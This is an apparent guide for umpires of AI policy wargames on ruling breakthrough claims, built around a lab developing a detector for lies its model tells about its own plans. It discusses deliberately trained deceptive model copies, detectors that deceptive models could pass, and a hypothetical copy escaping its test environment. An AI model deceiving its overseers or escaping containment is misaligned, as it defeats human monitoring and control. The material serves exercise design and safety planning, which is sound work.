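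An umpire with ten rulings to make won't do all this arithmetic. It's quicker to ask the technical adviser which step is most likely to fail, and how likely that step is to succeed with any fallbacks included. The whole plan can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest necessary step, so if the adviser gives the third step a 30% chance, the umpire can rule out a 58% chance for the plan.

The adviser should give the probability as a number. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025) suggests that when someone says an event will "definitely" happen or is "impossible", the umpire should ask for the percentage chance. Mouat also notes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean about 30%, which is roughly the right probability for many breakthrough claims. Umpires should also phrase the odds the same way each time, because, as Mouat warns in his earlier guide, people react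 differently to a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure.

### When the lab tries again every round

After a failed roll, the lab's player may make the same claim again next round. Mouat recommends at least six turns, so that players have to live with their earlier decisions. With a 28% chance in each of six rounds, the lab has an 86% chance of getting the detector at some point, even though the umpire thought it unlikely. Even a claim with an 8% chance per round has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in six rounds.

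A lab gets one action per turn, so if it spends all six turns on the detector, it can do nothing else. But most players would accept that if the detector would remove the main danger in the exercise. De Nooijer and Stolk instead charge money for each attempt. Their research rolls start at a 40% chance of success, so a company that can afford to try for a basic capability in all three turns has at least a 78% chance of getting it.

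Engle's *Free Engle Matrix Games* gives a short version of the rules that bans retries. On a roll of 6 or less, the action does not happen and cannot happen for the rest of the game. This is easy to apply, but one unlucky roll closes a whole field of research. Breakthroughs are better suited to a narrower rule, under which a failure rules out only this route on this model and the lab may come back with a different route.

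Another remedy is to set the chance for the whole exercise and divide it among the rounds. If the umpire thinks the lab has a 28% chance of success within six rounds, the chance in each round is about 5%. The umpire needs percentage dice for this, because requiring a given total or higher on two six-sided dice can't produce a chance close to 5%.

The umpire can also refuse a second roll unless something has changed, such as a new source of data or a result from another project. This gives players who dislike their odds a reason to prepare. Mouat lets them make a preparatory argument instead of rolling, which uses up a turn but improves their chance later. For big projects he requires up to three successful arguments, but no more, because otherwise one project would dominate the game. A lab that tries in all six rounds, with a 28% chance each time, has a 22% chance of getting three successes.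 An umpire could group the detector's five steps into three stages and require one successful argument for each.

The remedy closest to real research is for the umpire to roll secretly, before the lab's first attempt, to decide whether the route can work at all, say with a 50% chance. If it can, each attempt has a 56% chance of success; otherwise, every attempt fails. The lab's first attempt still has a 28% chance overall, but each failure makes it more likely that the route can't work, so a second attempt has a 17% chance and a third has 9%. However long the lab persists, its total chance never passes 50%. The lab's players must decide when to give up, as real researchers do. The umpire has to roll for the lab, or at least hide the total it needs, because otherwise a good roll that fails would tell the players that the route can't work.

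### Eloquence, seniority and shared blind spots

Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) makes the most direct case against ruling by argument. Dstl, the British defence ministry's science and technology laboratory, often uses matrix games and values them for teaching and for mapping out a new problem. It mostly criticises their use for analysis. Its criticisms are based on games that its staff designed, played or watched, without a controlled comparison, and it accepts that good design can deal with many of the problems it describes.

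One criticism is that matrix games reward people who speak clearly and confidently, and that the most senior or expert person often drives out other views. In an AI exercise, a former head of research at an AI company may be arguing about the detector with an official who has only just heard of interpretability. Written answers to the four questions help because the umpire can weigh them before anyone speaks. Mouat's card method also helps because people choose their estimates without discussion and reveal them together. When players vote by a show of hands, he has the most senior people vote last. He also stops interruptions.

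These measures limit the effect of rank and delivery, but players who are fluent in the subject still have an advantage. This is partly fair, since an expert's objection should weigh more. But a player who knows the vocabulary can make a route to a breakthrough sound more plausible than it is, and the umpire can't tell the difference. The technical adviser is the main safeguard, so the umpire should ask the adviser for reasons against every breakthrough claim, including those the adviser likes.

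Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Dstl says that players and adjudicators don't know what they don't know, so a game can proceed on false assumptions, and that collecting estimates from the whole room may reinforce group-think. If everyone present assumes that a model which passes its tests is honest, nobody will object that a deceptive model might pass them on purpose. Breaking the claim into steps doesn't solve this, because a step that nobody thinks of goes uncounted and the odds come out too high. The umpire can add a sixth step for whatever the room has missed, and giving it a 60% chance of success lowers the detector's odds from 8% to 5%. The 60% is a guess, but it is closer to the truth than treating the list as complete. It also helps to ask someone who won't be at the exercise to write down, before play, how the common claims could fail, though neither method will catch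 an assumption that the whole field shares.

Dstl also objects that there is little data or guidance for judging moves in an unbounded game, where anything is possible. The four questions narrow each claim, and Mouat's rules limit how much a team can attempt at once, but players still choose what to claim. Dstl responded by designing Contested, a game with a booklet that sets each action's chances of success before play begins.

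Dstl also complained about poor records. The umpire can fix this by writing down the reasons on each side, the odds and the roll, which takes about a minute.

### When nobody knows the parameters

For topics such as future technology, Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA recommends reaching rulings through argument, a method he calls "debate style". According to Burns and colleagues' account of his talk, adjudicators discuss what the players' moves would lead to, challenge one another and compromise on a plausible result. He considers this more robust than relying on dice alone because everyone can hear the reasoning and the experts may notice links between events that nobody has built into a model. He says confidence in the result should rise with the number of experts and how much they know.

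Sepinsky says the method works best with few players and suffers when teams submit moves with too little detail, which he attributes mostly to players' limited knowledge. The four questions help with missing detail. Sepinsky and Dstl both draw on long experience of running games, but neither offers an experiment comparing debate with another method on the same moves.

Sepinsky points out that people are social and trade their way to a compromise, which he counts as a strength. Dstl would see a risk of group-think in the same behaviour. Which of them is right about a given ruling depends on whether the experts know anything relevant to it. On the detector, they know a good deal about whether today's tools carry over from one model to the next, and a debate will bring that out. They know almost nothing about the scenario's invented model, so when they settle on 30% for that part, the figure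 is a compromise each of them can accept. The umpire can use it, but should record it as a choice made for the game and not as an expert forecast.

People who write a booklet of odds have no better evidence than an umpire does, but they have weeks to think, and Dstl put its outcomes through peer review and extensive playtesting. It makes sense to debate claims that an organiser can foresee, such as a deception detector, before the exercise and bring the odds along. The umpire can then keep debate on the day for claims that nobody foresaw.

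Jago (2025), in *Wargame Facilitation*, starts from the same uncertainty as Sepinsky but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Jago argues that adjudication is rarely appropriate in exploratory games, because nobody yet knows what the answers might be, and that a thought experiment needs a facilitator more than an umpire. For the detector, this would mean asking the players to suppose that it works and watching what they do. That is good advice for a seminar with everyone around one table, but it is harder to follow when a rival team in another room is deciding whether to attack the lab's data centre before the detector is ready. That team needs to know what its spies have seen, and the umpire can't tell them without deciding whether the detector exists.

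## What should a breakthrough cost in time and compute?

The rival team deciding whether to attack the lab's data centre also needs to know when the detector will be ready. The umpire can set a date by treating the claim as a research project and listing the researchers' time it needs, the experiments that must run one after another, the computing power, and the other work the lab must give up. In The Endgame, where teams had no budgets, a lab could have claimed the detector without giving up anything.

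### Drawing up the bill

Suppose the lab plans to train copies of its newest model to deceive in different ways, then check whether a classifier catches them. The training runs must happen one after another, because the staff design each new copy around whatever the classifier missed. The umpire and the technical adviser agree on the time and compute requirements below. All the numbers are invented.

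| Item | What the detector costs |
|---|---|
| Researcher time | Eight people for 40 weeks, not counting the weeks they spend waiting for runs |
| Experiments in sequence | Six training runs of two weeks each, 12 weeks in all |
| Computing power | 1,000 of the lab's 5,000 chips during the runs, or about 2 million chip-hours |
| Work given up | The eight people stop testing the lab's next product, which also comes out 2.4 weeks late |

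The runs delay the product because they use 1,000 of the 5,000 chips for 12 weeks, which is as much work as all 5,000 chips do in 2.4 weeks.

Time and computing power need separate entries because a project can be short of one and have plenty of the other. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, gives the AI 40 hours on a single GPU (the type of chip most AI runs on) and 120 hours of elapsed time, so an AI that uses its whole computing budget still leaves the chip idle for two thirds of the time. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to run roughly 150 jobs. A thousand chips could supply that much computing in less than two and a half hours, but they would not have let the agent finish that quickly, because it chose which hypotheses to keep as it went and built on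 those.

Players often forget that the project will take chips from other work, or say that the lab will use spare chips, but leading labs may not have many. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the chips this freed. If that is typical, the umpire can fairly ask which project will lose chips to the detector.

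### What faster researchers can shorten

Without help from AI, the detector takes 40 weeks of labour and 12 weeks of training runs, for a total of 52 weeks, or four rounds of 13 weeks. The lab's player then says that AI agents now do the lab's research ten times faster. The labour shrinks to four weeks, but the training runs still take 12, so the detector takes 16 weeks, three weeks longer than the round.

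The umpire therefore rules that the detector will not be ready this round. If nothing interrupts the work, it will be ready in three weeks, early in the next round. With the labour spread evenly over the six runs, the lab ends this round with four runs finished and the fifth a few days from completion.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for machines that split a job between processors. If a share *p* of the original time gets *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

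1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is 40/52, or about 0.77, and *s* is 10, so the project runs 3.25 times as fast. During play it is easier to divide the 40 weeks of labour by 10 and add the 12 weeks that cannot shrink, which gives 16 weeks.

| Speed of labour | Labour (weeks) | Training runs (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Whole project faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40 | 12 | 52 | – |
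| 2 times | 20 | 12 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 10 | 12 | 22 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 4 | 12 | 16 | 3.25 |
| 40 times | 1 | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 12 | 12 | 4.3 |

Labour would have to be 40 times faster for the detector to arrive on the last day of the round, and the total would be at least 12 weeks however fast the labour was. Whether the lab's agents are 20 or 100 times faster than people changes the total by about a week and a half, so the umpire can cut short an argument about it.

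The player does better to shorten the 12 weeks of runs. For example, the lab could start a run and, at the same time, three versions of the next one, one for each of the likeliest results. Two stages then take two weeks instead of four, and all six take six weeks. With four weeks of labour, the detector is ready after ten weeks, within the round. But the lab makes 12 runs instead of six, uses 4,000 chips at a time, and delays its product by 4.8 weeks. The umpire should allow this only if a later run needs what the lab learned from the earlier one, not the trained model itself. The lab must also have guessed the earlier result correctly, which the umpire can decide with a die roll.

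Players may also argue that their staff can work during the runs. The umpire should accept this for tasks that don't depend on the results, such as writing the report or preparing data. The 40 weeks in the example already exclude those tasks.

### How much faster is AI labour?

The player's figure was ten times, and there is little published evidence for any single figure. Another player may say 52 times, which comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The paper describes a test the company repeats with each new model, in which the model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

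The 52 is a speed-up of the code, not of the researcher, so it can't stand in for *s*. It doesn't shorten the lab's training runs either. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. A lab has presumably already removed most of the inefficiency from its own training code. The comparison between models over time is better evidence, and it shows fast improvement on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

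Another Anthropic figure is closer to what the umpire needs. In March 2026, the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The median answer was about 4 times, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. At 4 times, the detector takes 22 weeks. Anthropic's engineers also merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. People now struggle to review all that code, a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law predicts.

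#### Research with a score to climb

AI agents have already done safety research that resembles the detector project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. One was deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. For up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them against public benchmarks and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

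Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. The agents also had benchmarks to aim at. A lab that wants to detect unprompted deception in its newest model has no agreed benchmark for it, and may have no confirmed case to build one from.

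The speed depended on short experiments. Five agents testing 150 methods between them run about 30 each. If each run took two weeks, as in the detector project, the same search would last 60 weeks, however fast the agents thought. Chen and colleagues write that harder failures may appear only in long tasks and could need many long runs to observe, so alignment research may improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback comes easily.

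In an experiment closer to the lab's situation, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and reached 65% on an automated behaviour audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. This is a good precedent for a player who claims quick progress on known problems, but the audit covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

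#### Research without one

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An umpire should not treat that figure as a speed multiplier of 3.1 or 4.1, because it measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures.

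Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures come from OpenAI's classifier, which judged success only when it could determine the outcome. For the detector, they suggest that agents can do much of the work in day-long pieces while someone on the lab's staff supervises.

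In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use, and GPUs for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

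The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One of the questions, close to the running example, was how to build a detector that warns when a model meets data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent stopped with 59% of its credit unspent, so more labour of the same kind would probably not have saved the project.

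Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, and an umpire running a scenario set in 2028 may reasonably assume that agents have improved.

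For a scenario set close to the present, the umpire can split the labour between agents and people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents can do 30 of the 40 weeks of work ten times faster, while people need the other ten weeks to choose directions, judge results and review the work. The detector now takes 3 + 10 + 12 = 25 weeks, nearly two rounds. Even if the agents' share took no time, the detector would take 22 weeks.

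A lab that wants to trust its detector also needs time and compute to check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research by AI agents may contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors spot, even if no agent is sabotaging the work. The lab would then be confident in a detector that doesn't work. If the player wants to skip the checking, the umpire can shorten the project by the weeks it would have taken and keep any flaws in the detector secret.

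### Does scarce compute hold research back?

The estimate assumes that faster thinking does not shorten the 12 weeks of runs. Researchers who study the economics of AI disagree about how far that holds for the whole industry. If AI made research labour plentiful, a lab with the same chips might keep speeding up, or it might stall while its researchers wait to run experiments.

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour raises output only up to a limit set by compute. Suppose labour and compute count equally and a lab gets ten times the labour with the same chips. Its research output rises to about 4.6 times its original level if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't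 rise at all if the elasticity is zero.

Both elasticities come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute. It was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest current models that compute could run. Raw compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, but the largest models grew so quickly that one experiment at their scale became more expensive.

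The 27 observations are not enough to show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI in the same year has 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute, though the definitions may differ. A different fixed ratio would not change the elasticities, but a ratio that drifted over the ten years could make both wrong.

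Those who expect extra labour to make up for limited compute argue that researchers with more time to think can design experiments better, choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people, and found that it did in 49% of runs. His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't rule out experiments as the limit. It does include the chips that AI researchers run on, and a lab that automates more tasks with the same chips has fewer for each task. The umpire can therefore charge the detector project for the compute its agents use. In OpenAI's research organisation, the heaviest tenth of users each use more than $7,000 of AI a day at the company's public prices, so eight such people would use over $1.1 million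 in four working weeks.

There is also evidence that today's agents can't use extra compute well. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents repeated eight research tasks on much more powerful GPUs. An AI reviewer's average score for their papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the agents' weak point was designing experiments. This result is weak evidence about a future lab whose agents design experiments well, which is the kind of lab most breakthrough claims involve.

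*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists experimental compute among several shortages that could break the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. It estimates that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in a general index of AI capability makes research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been roughly 9% per point, though it seems to be growing. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

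*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the evidence on compute is mixed and that its implications depend on whether useful experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody outside the labs knows whether they do, but if so, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible.

### Ruling without settling the dispute

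An umpire has to rule on one project over a few months, which is easier than forecasting the industry. In the detector project, the umpire has to judge whether extra thinking could replace some of the six runs. If it could replace three, the detector would be ready in ten weeks, with four weeks for labour and six for the remaining three runs. If it can't replace any, the detector still takes 16 weeks.

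It helps to work out both dates first, because the dispute often makes no difference. On either date, the detector arrives within a round that represents two years, as in Intelligence Rising, and too late for a round that represents one month. The umpire has to choose between the dates only if a round represents between ten and 16 weeks, such as a 13-week round.

The umpire can then ask the technical adviser whether the result has to be shown on a full-size model. The lab claims that its detector works on its newest and largest model, so small experiments can guide the work but can't replace a test on that model, which favours keeping all six runs. A claim about a fixed fault in a small model is more like the work of Chen and colleagues, so the umpire can let fast agents save much more time.

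Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey for research managers that an umpire could put to the adviser in about a minute. It asks how much more progress the team would make if only its researchers doubled, if only its chips doubled, and if both doubled. If the adviser thinks that doubling the researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips, the umpire keeps the 12 weeks. An adviser who has managed such projects may answer these questions more reliably than one about elasticities.

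If the adviser can't say, the umpire should pick a rule before play and apply it to every team. A sensible default is that AI speeds up labour but not experiments, unless the team spends compute on parallel runs or accepts a less-tested detector. This makes players choose between speed, compute and confidence, and it stops a team from getting a faster laboratory by arguing about economics. The umpire can use this rule without claiming that compute really is the bottleneck. The umpire should tell players about the rule at the debrief, since a government team might otherwise leave believing that experiments will always give it a few months' warning.

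A written list of the time and compute a project needs also helps when another team interferes. Suppose the rival attacks after nine weeks and destroys the chips during the fourth run. The lab loses that run and needs four weeks to find replacement chips. The fourth run restarts at the end of week 13 and finishes two weeks later. The last two runs and the labour between them take about five more weeks, so the detector is ready after about 20 weeks instead of 16.

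## What can an umpire grant besides yes or no?

The rival's attack delayed the detector from week 16 to week 20, but the lab still got the tool it had asked for. An umpire can also reduce what a breakthrough covers, how well it works or whom it convinces. These partial successes often give players more to decide than a yes or no. The lab would simply switch on a fully working detector, but if it worked on only some of the lab's systems, somebody would have to choose what to do about the others.

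### Six ways to grant part of a claim

The lab's player claims to have a detector that catches at least 90% of the lies the newest model tells about its own plans and wrongly flags at most 1% of honest answers.

The umpire could grant the claim with a narrower scope, ruling that the detector works when the model chats with people but not when it carries out long research tasks alone. The lab then has to either put its research agents back under human review, which slows them down, or let them run unwatched.

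Lower reliability changes the staff's work more than one would expect from the percentages. Suppose the model gives 10,000 answers about its plans and 100 of them are lies. The detector the lab claimed to have would catch 90 lies and raise 99 false alarms, so nearly half of the warnings would be real. If the umpire instead grants a detector that catches six lies in ten and wrongly flags one honest answer in twenty, staff get 555 warnings, of which only 60 are real. The lab then has to pay people to check every warning or accept that staff will start to ignore them.

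The umpire might let the lab choose between this weaker detector at the end of the round and the full one three weeks into the next.

The umpire can also grant everything the lab asked for and add a side effect. To test the classifier, the lab trained copies of its model to deceive, and those copies still exist. A rival's spy might steal one, or the press might find out about them.

An umpire can grant a useful by-product from a failed project. The lab's player needed a 9 and rolled an 8, so the classifier caught only lies that staff had told the model to tell. It might still warn the lab if an intruder has instructed the model to mislead users, because the model would again be lying on instruction.

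Finally, the detector may work even though the lab can't prove it to anyone else. A regulator might want to examine the model's internals and the deceptive copies, and the lab might refuse. Proving to a rival state that the detector works is even harder.

Umpires can often find a limit among the objections players have already raised. In the argument over the detector, someone pointed out that the method had only worked on a smaller, older model, which suggests a narrower scope. Someone else said that three months left time for only one attempt, which suggests a later date. The lab had no confirmed case of unprompted lying, so it may be unable to prove that the detector catches any. Players will then have heard the reason for the limit before the ruling.

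One or two limits on a claimed breakthrough are usually enough. If a lie detector covers only one model, misses half the lies, arrives late and convinces nobody, the umpire has in effect refused the claim and should say so. If the umpire always grants something in between, players learn to claim a detector that catches 19 lies in 20 when they would be happy with 12. Full success and plain failure have to remain possible, and the simplest way to ensure that is to write down the outcomes and their odds before anyone rolls.

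### Writing the outcomes before the roll

Mouat (2013), in *The 4-Box Approach*, describes a quick way to do this for military wargames that examine a plan. He had noticed that planners often worked out a valid probability of success but spent too little time on what success or failure would look like. In his method, the group agrees on a broad chance of success, describes four outcomes and gives each a probability. With a 30% chance overall, and otherwise invented numbers, the detector's boxes might look like this:

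| Outcome | What happens to the detector | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Success | It works as claimed and does no serious harm | 20% |
| Unfortunate success | It works, but a rival steals a deceptive copy of the model | 10% |
| Common failure | The lab gives the chips to its next product before the last training run | 65% |
| Disaster | A deceptive copy escapes from its test environment into the lab's other systems | 5% |

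Common failure is the most likely way for the plan to fail. Mouat's example is a special forces raid to capture a terrorist leader. Most such operations fail because they never take place, for instance because equipment breaks down or the target moves. A research project may also fail for a mundane reason, such as losing its chips. Mouat lets the group leave out common failure if a team can try again without any real limit on time or resources. The lab can try again, but it would need to find the chips and time again, so common failure remains a possible outcome.

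A disaster, such as the failed American mission to rescue hostages in Tehran in 1980, has consequences far beyond the people taking part. Mouat warns groups not to waste time inventing bizarre "end of the world" scenarios, a warning that players in an AI exercise may need more than officers do.

He also suggests comparing the chances of unfortunate success and disaster. If they are equal, the group should ask whether that is right, since he expects unfortunate success to be more likely in most common military missions. For example, if the umpire's first draft gave both 10%, the umpire might lower disaster to 5% and move the other five points to common failure.

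Before the roll, the facilitator hands the dice to the player who is responsible for the risk and asks whether they accept the odds. Mouat thinks this may be the most important step. The head of the lab might see the 5% chance of disaster and decide to keep the deceptive copies on isolated machines, even if that adds two weeks. The umpire then lowers the chance and pushes back the delivery date.

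Mouat's 2025 slides list six outcomes, adding "culminating success" and "defeat". In military usage, an attack culminates when the force no longer has the strength to continue it. For the lab, a culminating success could be a detector that works but leaves the team too exhausted to adapt it to the next model.

Contested, the Dstl game with a booklet of odds, fixes graded outcomes even earlier. In 2021, Dstl began looking for a strategic game that kept some of a matrix game's speed and freedom but gave more repeatable results. It describes Contested as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players get a long list of actions to guide them. For each action, the booklet also gives the possible effects and a short text describing the result. A "four box" system determines the outcome. Dstl's presentation does not name the four boxes, so they may differ from Mouat's.

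Dstl favours writing outcomes in advance mainly for consistency. It says that adjudicators who interpret moves quickly may judge similar actions quite differently between games, or even within one. For example, an improvising umpire might give one lab a weak detector in the first round, then refuse a rival's equally good claim in the fourth because people in the room have grown more sceptical. With a booklet, both labs would face the same odds and the same range of good and bad results. Dstl also wanted officials to be able to play without gaming experts present, including during a real crisis.

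The booklet still reflects its authors' choices. Dstl says it designed the outcomes to drive play towards certain types of situation and away from others. An author who thinks deception detectors give labs false confidence could write that into every box. But other people can read the booklet before play, object to it and change it, which they can't do with an improvised ruling.

Improvised rulings fit the player's idea better than booklet entries do. The entry for "build a deception detector" is written before anyone knows that this lab trained deceptive copies, so its side effect may make no sense. *Contested* partly deals with this by letting experienced adjudicators elaborate on the text. For an AI exercise, an organiser could write one page for each common type of claim, with four outcomes and default odds, and let the umpire fill in the details on the day. The umpire should still note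 any change to the odds and the reason for it.

### Game truth, belief and proof

Even a clear outcome such as "it works" leaves open who believes it. For each breakthrough claim, the umpire needs to keep separate notes on the game truth, on what the team believes and on what outsiders accept. These can differ in several ways:

| Situation | Game truth | What the lab believes | What the regulator accepts |
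|---|---|---|---|
| Proven success | The detector works | It works | It works, because the regulator has tested it |
| Success without proof | The detector works | It works | Nothing yet, because the regulator has only the lab's word |
| False success | The detector misses unprompted lies | It works | Perhaps the same as the lab, if the regulator relies on the lab's tests |
| Missed success | The detector works | It failed, because one test went badly | The project failed |
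| Bluff | There is no detector | There is no detector | It works, until somebody asks for a demonstration |

The umpire decides what is true in the game and what evidence each team sees, but the players decide how their characters interpret that evidence. If nobody is playing the regulator, the press or the stock market, the white cell has to decide how they react.

Outsiders may also accept one part of a claim and doubt another. A lab that announces a detector is claiming that the tool exists, that it works, that it is the first of its kind and perhaps that the lab's AI did the research alone. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

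### The enzyme that two groups say they found

Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, shows how separate these parts can be. Anthropic said that its Claude model had "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

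Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report on Scripps News. But nobody knew what the system did. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that other scientists had not yet reviewed the work, and that Amodei called it "preliminary" when he addressed the UN Security Council.

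Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that the finding matched his group's unpublished research. The group had been sharing that research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* summarises his detailed chronology in Russian. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022. More than a year before the announcement, he says, his group identified the associated RNA molecules by analysing data from the same 2022 experiment that, in Anthropic's account, the AI had located by itself. He also says he uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts about the enzymes to Claude over three years.

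Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his material.

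If Mestre is right that the two findings are essentially the same, the pattern is more likely to be real, but the claim that it was new is weaker. Anthropic had already acknowledged that other researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the repeats beside it as new.

The claim about the AI's independence is harder to check. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA sequences directly and recognises the odd repeats. It also traces this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is evidence that the agent noticed the pattern, but it comes from the company making the claim, and it doesn't settle how much the researchers' expertise shaped the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the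 University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Anthropic had firmer physical evidence for its next biology result. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a Russian news report from November, describes a search for vaults, hollow protein shells that biologists knew from animals and plants. Claude helped choose 44 candidate genes from bacteria, other microbes and viruses. Researchers put the genes into *E. coli*, and 15 of them yielded soluble proteins that the team could purify. Electron microscope images confirmed that seven of those proteins formed vault-like structures. Mestre questioned this result too, because he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such proteins assemble. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses. The microscope images are good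 evidence that the structures form, but they can't show where the idea came from.

An umpire can run the detector announcement the same way. Markets and rival governments react in the round when the lab announces the detector, and outside tests arrive a round or two later. The white cell might play an academic who says she described the method to the lab's chatbot two years ago. Her claim wouldn't change the game truth about the detector, but the lab could lose the regulator's goodwill just when it needs permission to deploy.

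### A passed test that is wrong

In a false success, the umpire secretly rules that a method doesn't work, but the team gets results that suggest it does. The umpire needs to decide how often this should happen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab's method has a 30% chance of being sound, meaning that it would catch lies the model tells for its own purposes. The lab tests the method on its collection of ordered lies. The test passes 95% of sound methods but also 40% of unsound ones, because many methods that recognise ordered lies miss the other kind. Out of 1,000 such projects:

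- 300 have a sound method, and 285 of these pass the test.
- 700 have an unsound method, and 280 of these pass.

Of the 565 projects that pass, 285 are sound, so a pass raises the chance that the method works from 30% to just over 50%. A fail is much more informative, because only 15 of the 435 failed projects, about 3%, have a sound method.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. The odds after a pass are the odds before it multiplied by how much likelier a sound method is to pass:

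(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.95 / 0.40) ≈ 1.02

Odds of 1.02 to 1 are about 50%.

During play, the umpire can do this with one hidden roll of percentage dice. A roll of 1 to 29 means the method is sound and passes the test. A roll of 30 to 57 means it is unsound but passes, which is the false success. A 58 means it is sound but fails, and anything higher means it is unsound and fails. The umpire tells the lab only "passed" or "failed". Mouat's four-box roll can't produce a false success, because the head of the lab rolls the dice and would see which box came up.

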